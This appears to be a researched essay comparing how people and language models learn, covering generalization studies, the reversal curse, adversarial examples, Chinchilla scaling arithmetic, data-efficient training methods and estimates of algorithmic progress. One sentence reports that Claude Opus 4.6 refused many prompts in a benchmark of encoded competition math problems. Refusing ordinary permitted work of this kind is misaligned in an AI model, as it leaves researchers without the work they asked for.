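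Sutskever compares a model to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. He contrasts this student with one who practices for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career. But in this comparison, the second student both needs a hundredth of the practice and has skills that carry over to other work. Patel separates these two advantages in the interview, asking first why models need so much more data than people, and then why they are so much harder to teach, apart from the amount of data.

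Sutskever accepts that evolution may have prepared people to see and move. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have done the same, so, like Byrnes, he attributes people's ability to learn them to a better general method of learning. The argument is stronger for programming than for mathematics, since people are probably born with a sense of small numbers and simple geometry. He said he had ideas about what the method is but would not describe them.

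In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its priors, its experience and how much new situations differ from earlier ones. Without its weights and averages, his formula is generalization difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. A system can therefore score higher by needing less experience or by coping with greater novelty. A program gets no credit for passing a test if it has already practiced every situation in it.

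Chollet calls the narrowest kind of generalization "local"; an example is recognizing cats in new photographs after training on similar ones. Broad generalization would let a robot make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered. Extreme generalization covers tasks that share only abstract features with anything the learner has met, and in 2019 he attributed it only to people and possibly other intelligent animals. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that acquiring skills efficiently is everything people mean by intelligence.

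In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen starts from a list of anomalies in LLMs. GPT-3 could memorize whole pages after training on them once, which most people can do only with special techniques. Even a poor LLM from 2024 could answer questions on far more subjects than any person. Yet LLMs make elementary errors on material even when they seem to have had plenty of examples of it. Branwen suspects that these strengths and weaknesses have the same cause, because a learner that memorizes too much can get by without finding the underlying rule.

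Branwen sees a human parallel in people with extraordinary memories. Solomon Shereshevsky, whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied, could remember exactly how a face had looked but had trouble recognizing it when he saw it again. Such cases are rare and often involve other neurological problems, so they are weak evidence. Branwen also points out that in experiments on ordinary people, better memorization seems to help understanding.

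### A test that would separate the two

A learner may need few examples but generalize poorly from them. For example, a tourist might memorize a Hungarian sentence after hearing it twice but be unable to use any of its words in another sentence. Other learners need many examples but generalize widely, like a child who practices addition for months and can then add numbers of any length.

A researcher could tell these advantages apart by first training two learners to the same accuracy on one kind of problem. Suppose both practice three-digit sums until they get 90 percent of new ones right, which takes the first learner 200 examples and the second 20,000. Both then try six-digit sums, which need the same method. If both fall to 80 percent, the first learner needs fewer examples, but the two generalize equally well to longer sums. If the first falls to 85 percent and the second to 30, the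 first also generalizes better.

The altered problems must not be much harder than the originals. *RIDE* (2025) reports that rewriting competition problems lowered models' scores by an average of about 22 percent, but the rewriting was meant to make the problems harder, so it would probably have lowered people's scores too. People also have to take the same test, and neither people nor models should have practiced the altered versions. Few experiments meet all these conditions.

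### Altered problems

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) follows up an earlier study in which GPT-3 did as well as students, or better, on most types of letter puzzle. In one such puzzle, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell gave people and three GPT models similar puzzles using an alphabet with some letters moved, or symbols in place of letters. People's scores on simple puzzles stayed high, while the models' fell sharply. Both did poorly on complicated puzzles, even with the normal alphabet.

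They found a similar difference in puzzles with a grid of numbers. The models did worse when the blank square was moved from its usual corner, but the people did not. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either group.

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 did about as well as people on the reordered alphabets when it could run code to count positions. This suggests that the models had trouble with counting, not analogy. Even so, a model that could find the next letter only in the usual alphabet had learned that skill more narrowly than people have.

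Changes to school math problems have had less consistent effects. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 problems into templates and generated new versions with different details. The score of Google's Gemma-7b fell from 50 percent on the originals to 25.6 percent on the new versions. When *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the test, the same model scored 48 percent on the originals and 47.7 percent on the new versions, although the score of Microsoft's phi-2 fell by 20 points. Across 15 models, the average fall was 7.7 points in the first study and 5.4 in the second.

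Adding a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer lowered accuracy more, by up to 65 percent, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026). These math results include no human scores, so we can't tell from them how much of the drop is specific to models.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), the best recent comparison with people, tested nine models and 100 people on 30 riddles and on versions altered to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. The models averaged 84.9 percent on the original riddles and 50.7 percent on the altered ones, while people scored 50.5 and 80.5 percent.

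The models' errors on the altered riddles nearly always came from treating them as trick questions. Memorization was partly responsible. When given the first 40 percent of an original riddle, some models could reproduce much of the rest. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to get the original right and the altered version wrong.

This is good evidence that familiar wording can mislead a model, but it doesn't measure how much people's accuracy drops when a familiar problem changes. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so both versions were new to the participants, and the originals were harder. Each person also answered three questions of each kind in one session and might have noticed that some had no trick. The models got each question separately, with their extended reasoning turned off.

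The models also varied widely around this average. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91 percent of all the questions right. Half of the questions were altered, so even if it got every original right, it must have got about 82 percent of the altered ones right, slightly more than people did.

Step-by-step reasoning does not always remove the problem, however. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often because they reproduced the usual solution. Prompting for structured reasoning helped but did not close the gap.

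Other changes to the wording hardly affect leading models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) altered the text of competition math problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or mixing two problems together, and told the models how to decode it. Some open models lost more than half their accuracy on average, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts. The researchers assume the decoding is trivial for a person with pen and paper, but people might easily make mistakes copying out a long problem letter by letter.

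### Facts learned in one direction

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can usually answer both "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" and "Who was the first woman in space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that language models often cannot answer both kinds of question. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, with 30 paraphrases of each. The model was right 96.7 percent of the time when a question gave the description and asked for the name, the same order as in training, but only 0.1 percent of the time when the question gave the name and asked for the description.

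This can happen because in ordinary training, a model can learn to predict the name after the description without having to learn to predict the description after the name. But when the statement is in the context window, a model can answer in either direction, so it does understand the relation.

Berglund and colleagues did not give people the same facts to learn. They mention that people also find it harder to recite the alphabet backward, but they know of no human effect as extreme. In experiments where people memorize pairs of unrelated words, they can usually recall either word from the other about equally well. These experiments are a closer comparison than the alphabet, though people who expect a memory test may rehearse the pairs in both directions.

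The failure matters less for some real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time but, given one of those parents, could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. Many people who know of Tom Cruise would not recognize his mother's name either. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) adds that ordinary sentences often change meaning when reversed, so a model that reversed every sentence it read would learn many false things.

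Changing the training can also reduce the problem. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that training on text both forward and backward, while keeping names intact, reduced the failure and in some cases eliminated it. With the same amount of original text, the method also improved results on standard tests, though it used more computation.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined models that had learned to answer correctly in both directions by learning to fill in hidden words. The forward and reverse versions of a fact were far apart inside the networks, which suggests that the models had learned two separate facts instead of one that works both ways.

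### The same facts in context and in training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either in its context window or through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's parameters. When tested on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, the model answered reversed questions almost perfectly from context. After ordinary fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, worse than guessing, because it tended to choose names it had been trained to produce.

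The researchers also built a set of facts about 110 categories, using invented words so that the model could not rely on its earlier training. For example, if gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, then gruds are rony. The model drew more of these conclusions when the facts were in its context than when it had been fine-tuned on them. But it did poorly both ways when the only fact given about a category was which larger group it belonged to.

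This is the clearest evidence that generalization can vary while the number of examples stays the same. The model and its prior knowledge were also the same, so only the way of learning differed. On the largest datasets, the context held only an eighth of the documents, since some facts appeared more than once, and learning from context still did better overall.

As in SEAL, the researchers then had a model write out reversals and other conclusions to train on. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these conclusions did about as well as learning from context, and sometimes better. Much of the weakness therefore arose because ordinary training did not make the model draw conclusions it was able to draw. People may draw some of these conclusions when they think over what they have read.

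### Adversarial examples and catapulting

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to fool a network. In 2014, adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda made a network classify it as a gibbon, although a person could see no difference. Branwen notes that a decade of proposed defenses has not solved the problem. Training a network on adversarial images offers some protection but tends to make it worse at classifying ordinary ones. Researchers have also made images that fool people, but the effect is small unless they distort the image heavily.

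Adversarial images are a somewhat unfair test for networks, because an attacker can use backpropagation to calculate which change to each pixel will most increase a network's error, and nobody can do this with a brain. If someone could, people might have similar weaknesses. But adversarial images made for one network often fool other networks and have much less effect on people, so people are probably more robust to them.

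Branwen's explanation relies on a mathematical argument that a network with too few parameters has to approximate the curved boundaries between categories with straight pieces. This leaves gaps where a tiny change can push an image into the wrong category. By the argument's rough estimates, networks trained on ImageNet's labeled photographs would need at least 100 times as many parameters to avoid this.

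His speculative proposal for training enormous networks on small datasets, which he calls catapulting, starts from an effect called grokking. Researchers discovered it in small networks learning arithmetic. The network first memorizes the answers in its training set and fails on almost all new problems. If training continues long enough and keeps shrinking the parameters, the network sometimes begins to solve new problems too. Memorized answers need large, precise parameters, so the shrinking favors a simpler solution, the actual arithmetic rule.

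Waiting for this to happen in an LLM would take far too much computation. Branwen proposes alternating between large parameter changes, which would move the network away from a solution based on memorization, and small ones, which would let it settle into a better one. The network would have 10 to 100 trillion parameters and train on about 100 million words. He expects it to do badly until late in training, but then to resist adversarial examples and handle hard problems well, though it would remember few facts.

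Testing the hypothesis may be feasible. By the usual rule for training compute, training a model with 100 trillion parameters on a dozen passes through 100 million words would take about 10^24 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6. Branwen suggests starting with arithmetic and small images. Until someone runs such a test, the hypothesis is supported mainly by results from tiny networks and by the fact that it offers a single explanation for the anomalies he describes.

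### Where people fail to transfer

People are also bad at applying what they know to problems that look different. In a 1980 experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, people had to work out how to destroy a tumor with rays that, at full strength, would also harm healthy tissue. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. Some participants had just read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. Most of them still missed the solution until someone told them the story might help.

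The same problem appears in school subjects. Miriam Bassok and Holyoak found in 1989 that students who had learned a method in algebra often applied it to physics problems, but students who had learned it in physics hardly ever used it in algebra. In Brazil, Terezinha Carraher and colleagues (1985) studied five children who sold goods in street markets. The children got 98 percent of sums right while selling but only 37 percent when they did the same kinds of sums as written arithmetic. They had plenty of practice, yet the change of setting lowered their accuracy more than the changes to school math problems lowered the accuracy of most of the models.

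Chollet notes that people are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple program that always goes to the farthest remaining point. He thinks people rely on evolved perception and navigation skills, which would explain why the ability disappears when the goal changes.

These results weaken the claim that people learn general rules wherever models learn narrow ones. The experiments used different tasks and different amounts of practice, so they don't show that people and models learn equally narrow rules. People also had little difficulty with some of the changes that lowered models' performance most, such as a blank square in a new place.

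### What new proofs can show

Models have also generalized well beyond their training examples. GPT-6 solved open mathematical problems, and it could not have recalled the solutions because none existed yet. It may have combined known techniques, as mathematicians do. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, which is another sign that training can produce skills that transfer to new problems.

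Neither result settles Sutskever's complaint, which is about reliability. Because proofs can be checked, a system can try thousands of approaches to a theorem, discard the ones that fail and still succeed. An employee answering a client's unusual question often gets one try and has no way to check the answer. A model could therefore be better than people at finding new results and worse at avoiding simple mistakes. New proofs do rule out the stronger claim that models can only repeat what they have seen.

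### One advantage or two

Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes intelligence as needing little data to work competently in a field. If competence includes handling the unusual cases that come up at work, this definition already covers generalization. A learner that generalizes poorly can reach the same competence only by training on more of those cases, so it will look less sample-efficient.

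Weak generalization alone could produce a large gap in how much data learners need. Suppose a task can vary in ten independent ways, each with two forms. A learner that learns each variation separately might need about 20 examples, while one that has to see every combination needs 2^10, or 1,024. This is an extreme case, since networks do learn to combine many things.

The experiment by Lampinen and colleagues shows that generalizing better is still separate, in principle, from needing fewer examples. But in practice, many of the failures above shrink when developers add suitable training examples or have the model work out more conclusions from the examples it has, so those failures are part of the gap in data and computation. Adding a further human advantage for generalization to Patel's million-fold ratio therefore probably counts some of the same weakness twice.

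Adversarial examples are the best candidate for a separate human advantage, because more data and a decade of work have not eliminated them. The evidence from reasoning problems is weaker, since some leading models now handle altered versions about as well as people do, or with little loss of accuracy. Showing a separate human advantage in reasoning would require matching people and current models on familiar problems, giving both unlimited time, and finding that the models still lost more accuracy when the problems changed.

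## Whether larger models or more computation can replace data

Larger networks usually need less data to reach a given level of performance, and a brain is larger than any artificial network if one synapse counts as one parameter. People might therefore need little data simply because their brains are so large. A lifespan limits how much an animal can experience, so evolution may have favored brains with many connections relative to their experience. Patel rejects this explanation in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He calculates that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by only about a factor of ten, and concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether".

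### The Chinchilla formula

Patel's calculation relies on a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. For each one they recorded the loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. They then fitted this formula to the results:

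L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, doubling the number of parameters removes a little over a fifth of the size term.

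In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which affected the data exponent most.

### An infinitely large model

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. In the best split, moving a little computation from one to the other no longer lowers the loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds this point by setting the derivative of the loss to zero, which gives:

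α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

If the data term at this point is Q, the size term is (β/α) × Q, and their sum is (1 + β/α) × Q. If the model becomes infinitely large, the size term disappears, so the data term can grow to (1 + β/α) × Q without raising the total loss. Since the data term is B/D^β, the number of tokens can fall by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
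|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| 1 + β/α | 1.84 | 2.05 |
| Largest possible saving in data | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its limited size added about 0.082 to its loss and its limited data added about 0.075. An infinitely large model could reach the same total loss with about 190 billion tokens. That is about seven times less data, so Patel's factor of about ten is slightly high.

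Most of the saving comes from the first increases in size. The next table uses the corrected constants and starts from a model with the best split.

| Increase in model size | Reduction in data | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.15 times |
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 20 times | 4.1 times | 4.8 times |
| 100 times | 5.3 times | 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 times | 160 times |
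| Infinite | 7.1 times | infinite |

Patel compares a brain's 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion parameters in a leading model, a factor of 20. By this formula, a model 20 times larger would need about a quarter of the data. But a person receives about 270 million tokens of language by adulthood, and the largest open training sets have 150,000 times as many. Even the full sevenfold reduction would leave the training data about 20,000 times larger than what a person receives.

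Patel adds that different constants would not change the nature of the result. The saving is finite for any positive exponents, but its size depends heavily on them. If both exponents were 0.1, an infinitely large model could need about 1,000 times less data. The measured exponents are around three times that high, and changing β by its standard error only moves the saving between 6.9 and 7.4 times, so Patel's argument is sound within the formula.

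### Applying the formula to people

The formula describes models that see each piece of text about once. Hoffmann and colleagues had more text than they used, so they never needed to repeat it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues point out in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that the formula's predictions may not hold for repeated data. The formula doesn't cover a person who goes over a memory, or a network that trains on the same book ten times.

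A brain's ratio of data to synapses is also far outside that range. Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter, while a person with 100 trillion synapses and 270 million tokens has about 0.000003 tokens per synapse. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the five models with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, did worse than the formula predicted. This result gives no direct support to the idea that enormous networks learn well from little data, but it may only mean that the usual training settings don't suit networks this large relative to their data.

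The formula may also extrapolate poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions got worse as the computation used by the predicted models rose above that of the models used to fit it. The formula also adds separate terms for size and data, an assumption that Patel's argument needs. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which size and data interact. In one set of tests, its errors on models larger than those used to fit it were about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. Such a law could give a maximum saving other than seven or eight.

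A more basic problem is that the formula predicts loss on the next token, and people were worse at predicting the next token than even small models in the experiments by Shlegeris and colleagues. A curve of loss against data therefore can't show how people compare with models, because nobody knows how much text a model needs to match what people can do with language beyond prediction. The formula does support the narrower conclusion that making today's models larger, without changing anything else, would not let them reach the same loss with anything close to the amount of text a person encounters.

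### Going over the same text again

The simplest way to get more from limited text is to train on it repeatedly. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 passes over the same text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5 percent higher than a model of the same size trained on one pass over 178 billion tokens.

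Later passes are worth less. If U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, the researchers estimate the equivalent amount of fresh text as:

U + 15 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

This comes to 3.7 times the unique text for 4 passes, about 10.5 times for 16 passes and about 15 times for 40 passes, and it can never exceed 16 times. These figures are a little optimistic because the full formula also discounts parameters beyond the number that suits the unique text.

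With only 100 million tokens, the best model had far more parameters than usual and made many passes over the text. It used about 7,000 times as much computation as the standard single-pass model for that amount of text and had less than half the loss. Adding still more parameters or passes made the loss rise again because the networks fit the training text too closely. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that suitable methods for limiting this overfitting, known as regularization, could prevent the rise.

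### Stronger regularization and groups of models

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models can make up for limited data, using 200 million tokens of web text, less than a person receives by adulthood. The models were trained with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step of training. With the usual amount, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best amount for the largest models was 30 times higher, and with that change the loss kept falling as the models grew, even when they had 140 times as many parameters per token as Chinchilla.

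In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen asks how sample-efficient extremely large models would be, and whether better regularization would help if the gains from size ran out. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that regularization does help, but that the gains from size then run out quickly. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the best ordinary recipe would with 2.09 times as much text. By their fitted curve, an infinitely large model would raise this only to 2.29 times. The ordinary recipe already included repeated passes over the text, so these savings are in addition to any from repetition.

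Training several networks helped more than making one network larger. The researchers trained networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Three networks with 300 million parameters each did better than a single network of infinite size was predicted to do. This may be because each network tends to learn only some of the useful patterns in the text, and networks with different starting points learn different ones.

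An ensemble of five networks, each with 1.4 billion parameters, did as well as the ordinary recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. The predicted limit for infinitely many infinitely large networks was 5.17 times. If each of the five made 16 passes over the text, as the researchers' rule for ensembles implies, training them took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. That is ten times as much computation as the single regularized network used, and it reduced the text needed by a further factor of about 1.8.

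Running many networks for every answer takes a lot of computation, but it may not be necessary. Kim and colleagues used eight networks of 300 million parameters to generate text, then trained a single network of that size on a mixture of this text and the original. It kept 83 percent of the improvement gained by using eight networks. A small model can therefore keep much of the saving in data, although the larger group must still be trained first.

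Their most striking result came from further training an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble that used 4 billion tokens did better on math tests than a single model trained on all 73 billion, which the researchers count as a 17.5-fold data saving. But the single model used another team's training settings. Processing fewer examples at each step had alone raised the average score on the smaller dataset from 30.6 to 34.5 percent, so some of the saving comes from better tuning.

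*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reduced the computation needed for ensembles. Its program repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, and saves a copy of the network at every low point. Raising the rate again moves the network toward a different solution. Most new copies also train to match the probabilities that the previous copy gave to every possible token, which contain more information than the correct token alone. Finally, the program uses a small amount of held-out text to decide how much weight to give each copy's predictions.

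The test used networks of 1.8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens of web text, or about 75 million words. Eight separately trained networks, with a combined 256 passes through the text, matched a standard model trained on about ten times as much text. The new method matched the eight networks after about 56 passes. After 256 passes it matched a standard model trained on about 12 times as much text, and after 960 passes, about 12.9 times as much.

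Each pass takes about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP. A standard model with 20 tokens per parameter could train on a billion fresh tokens with about 3 × 10^17 FLOP. The tenfold saving in text therefore required about 900 times as much computation with separate networks and about 200 times as much with the new method, not counting the computation for running earlier copies. The step from 12 to 12.9 times nearly quadrupled the computation.

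A person still learns far more from a similar number of words. The best version answered 49 percent of questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a test of grade-school science where guessing gives about 25 percent. But people also learn about the world from things other than text, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the network.

### Writing new text from old

A model can also rewrite its training text instead of rereading it. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched a collection for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and a program based on it. They trained a model to write the second document of each pair from the first, then used it to write new documents based on the whole collection. They then trained a fresh model on the old and new text together. The new documents often kept the main idea of the original but changed the genre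 or the details.

They compared this with two other 3-billion-parameter models, one that made 20 passes over its text and one that had up to 20 times as much unique text. The synthetic documents raised question-answering accuracy by up to about 60 percent as much as the additional unique text did.

The saving is less than twelvefold because the first model had already learned a lot from its 20 passes. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that 20 passes over a text are worth about as much as one pass over almost 12 times as much fresh text. The model with 20 times as much unique text therefore had only about 1.7 times as much effective data. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the data, 60 percent of this gain is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as much data.

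The final training runs were equally long, but the model that wrote the documents had already been pretrained on the same collection. If that pretraining run was as long as the final one, the whole procedure took a little over twice as much computation.

### Practice on cellular automata

Another approach is to teach a network some useful skills before training it on language. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used cellular automata, which are grids of cells in which each cell changes according to the state of its neighbors. Each sequence of grids followed a different random rule, so the network had to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the later ones. The network trained on 164 million tokens of these sequences before it trained on ordinary text.

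The practice lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error based on the loss, by about 4 to 6 percent in most of the tests. The networks also needed 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens to match an ordinary network's final result, even counting the grids. This would be unusually useful because it saves both data and computation. Lee and colleagues argued that the gain did not depend on how the parameters were initialized, because it persisted in models with up to 3 billion parameters.

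Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of these experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and found a similar gain of 5.4 percent. Changing only the scale of the random starting values that represent tokens then improved the ordinary model by 9 percent and eliminated the benefit of the grids. At least in that experiment, practice on the grids had mostly made up for poorly scaled starting values.

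In further tests with only 50 million or 100 million tokens of ordinary text, training on the grids still helped, even with better starting values, when its computation was added to the usual training. The benefit was gone by a billion tokens. When Stern and colleagues held the total computation fixed, extra passes over the same 100 million tokens lowered the loss more than any of the synthetic material they tried. They also found that networks quickly lost their skill at predicting the synthetic data once training switched to ordinary text. Their largest model had 881 million parameters, so they did not directly test the sizes at which Lee and colleagues reported some of their gains.

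### What the savings cost

For each of these results, the table shows how much extra text would have given the same improvement. The comparisons differ, so multiplying the savings together would count some of them twice.

| Method | Worth how much more text | Compared with | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes | almost 4 times | one pass | no increase over fresh text |
| 16 passes | up to about 10 times | one pass | at least 1.5 times as much as fresh text |
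| One regularized network of 1.4 billion parameters | 2.1 times | best ordinary recipe with repetition | 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Five such networks | 3.75 times | best ordinary recipe with repetition | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP |
| *q0*, 56 passes | about 10 times | standard model | about 200 times as much as fresh text |
| *q0*, 960 passes | about 12.9 times | standard model | about 2,000 times as much as fresh text |
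| Synthetic documents | about 1.4 times | 20 passes | a little over twice as much |
| Cellular automata, Lee and colleagues | 1.3 to 1.6 times | no practice | less in total |
| Cellular automata, Stern and colleagues | no gain | same computation spent on text | no increase |

Methods that need little extra computation save only a little data, and those that save a lot mostly need a great deal more computation. This weakens the large savings as evidence that people's overall advantage is disappearing. Suppose a company applied the tenfold saving from *q0* to a model as large as Grok 4, and doing so again took 200 times as much computation. If the original run used 40 trillion tokens, the model would have about 15,000 times as much text as a person instead of 150,000 times. But its training would take 10^29 FLOP, about 100,000 times the central estimate for a human lifetime instead of 500 times.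 Nobody knows whether the same increase would apply at that scale, but the extra computation helps to explain why companies prefer to buy more text while they can.

Using more computation to save data does not bring Byrnes's gaming GPU any closer, but the amount of computation needed for a given saving can fall. Four passes over the text take no extra computation, and *q0* achieved the tenfold data saving with less than a quarter of the passes that separate networks needed. Kim and colleagues also found that their methods saved roughly the same proportion of text across datasets of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. If this holds for larger datasets, each new method reduces the text a model needs by a constant factor but does not change how quickly the loss falls as text is added. People could be on a different curve from today's models because the brain combines many such improvements, or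 because it uses one method that nobody has found.

Like the BabyLM models, even the longest *q0* run used much less computation than a brain. It used about 10^13 FLOP per unique token, roughly 350 times less than a brain's lifetime computation divided by the number of tokens a person receives. The difference is probably smaller if only the brain's computation for language is counted, but people may learn from few words partly because their brains do so much computation for each one.

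Researchers could test whether more computation can replace data by using 10^24 FLOP to train on only as much text as a person encounters. That is about 1,000 times as much computation as the longest *q0* run used. Kim and colleagues' curves predict that using the extra computation for larger networks and ensembles would bring little improvement. A large gain would probably require a different training method, such as Branwen's catapulting.

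## How fast algorithms are improving

Published estimates of how fast training methods are improving range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year, largely because they measure different things. Few of them measure how much a model learns from each example.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If reaching a test score takes 10^24 FLOP one year and 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP the next, methods have become four times more efficient. A developer who still uses 10^24 FLOP then has 4 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute.

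The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, including each model's size, training data and error at predicting standard collections of text. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula that multiplies the number of parameters and the number of tokens by factors that grow every year. The faster these factors grow, the fewer parameters and tokens a later model needs to reach the same error. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months (95 percent confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold improvement each year.

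This estimate covers only pretraining. It also depends on separating the effects of better methods from those of larger training runs, which is difficult because methods improved and training runs grew over the same years.

### Rival estimates

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. In a passage that Byrnes quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Amodei describes a stream of improvements, many worth about 1.2-fold, some twofold and a few tenfold. He includes more efficient use of chips as well as better model designs. His team's 2020 estimate, which left out hardware efficiency, was 1.68-fold a year.

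*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and others, tracked the price of using a model rather than the computation needed to train it. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. For open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, they attributed about threefold a year to algorithms. But prices are a poor guide to training efficiency, because a developer can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training computation can cut the computation per answer about tenfold.

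Aaron Scher's estimate is the highest. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he tracked the smallest amount of training computation that models from 2023 to 2025 had used to reach each of several scores on a combined index. The median trend across these scores was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was almost 60-fold. After considering other evidence, he guessed 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

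Scher calls this catch-up progress because it measures how quickly developers can match a score that someone has already reached. Later developers have an advantage because they can train on the earlier model's answers. The method is also sensitive to individual models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the training computation about a month after Grok 4's release. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5^12, or more than 200-million-fold, in a year.

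Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study and wrote the Epoch AI article, now guesses that progress is about tenfold a year once later stages of training are included, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He acknowledges that the 2024 method assumed all developers had equally good software at any given time, and that correcting this could make growth as much as nine times slower. He still thinks a fast rate is more likely because several methods, though imperfect, suggest it. Epoch AI's page of AI trends, updated in November 2026, gives rates for training compute and chip prices but none for algorithms.

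| Estimate | What it tracks | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining computation for a given prediction error, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times |
| Amodei | Cost of training a model to a given ability, 2025 | about 4 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models, excluding cheaper hardware | about 3 times |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Least training computation for a score already reached, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times |
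| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training computation for a given ability | about 10 times |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

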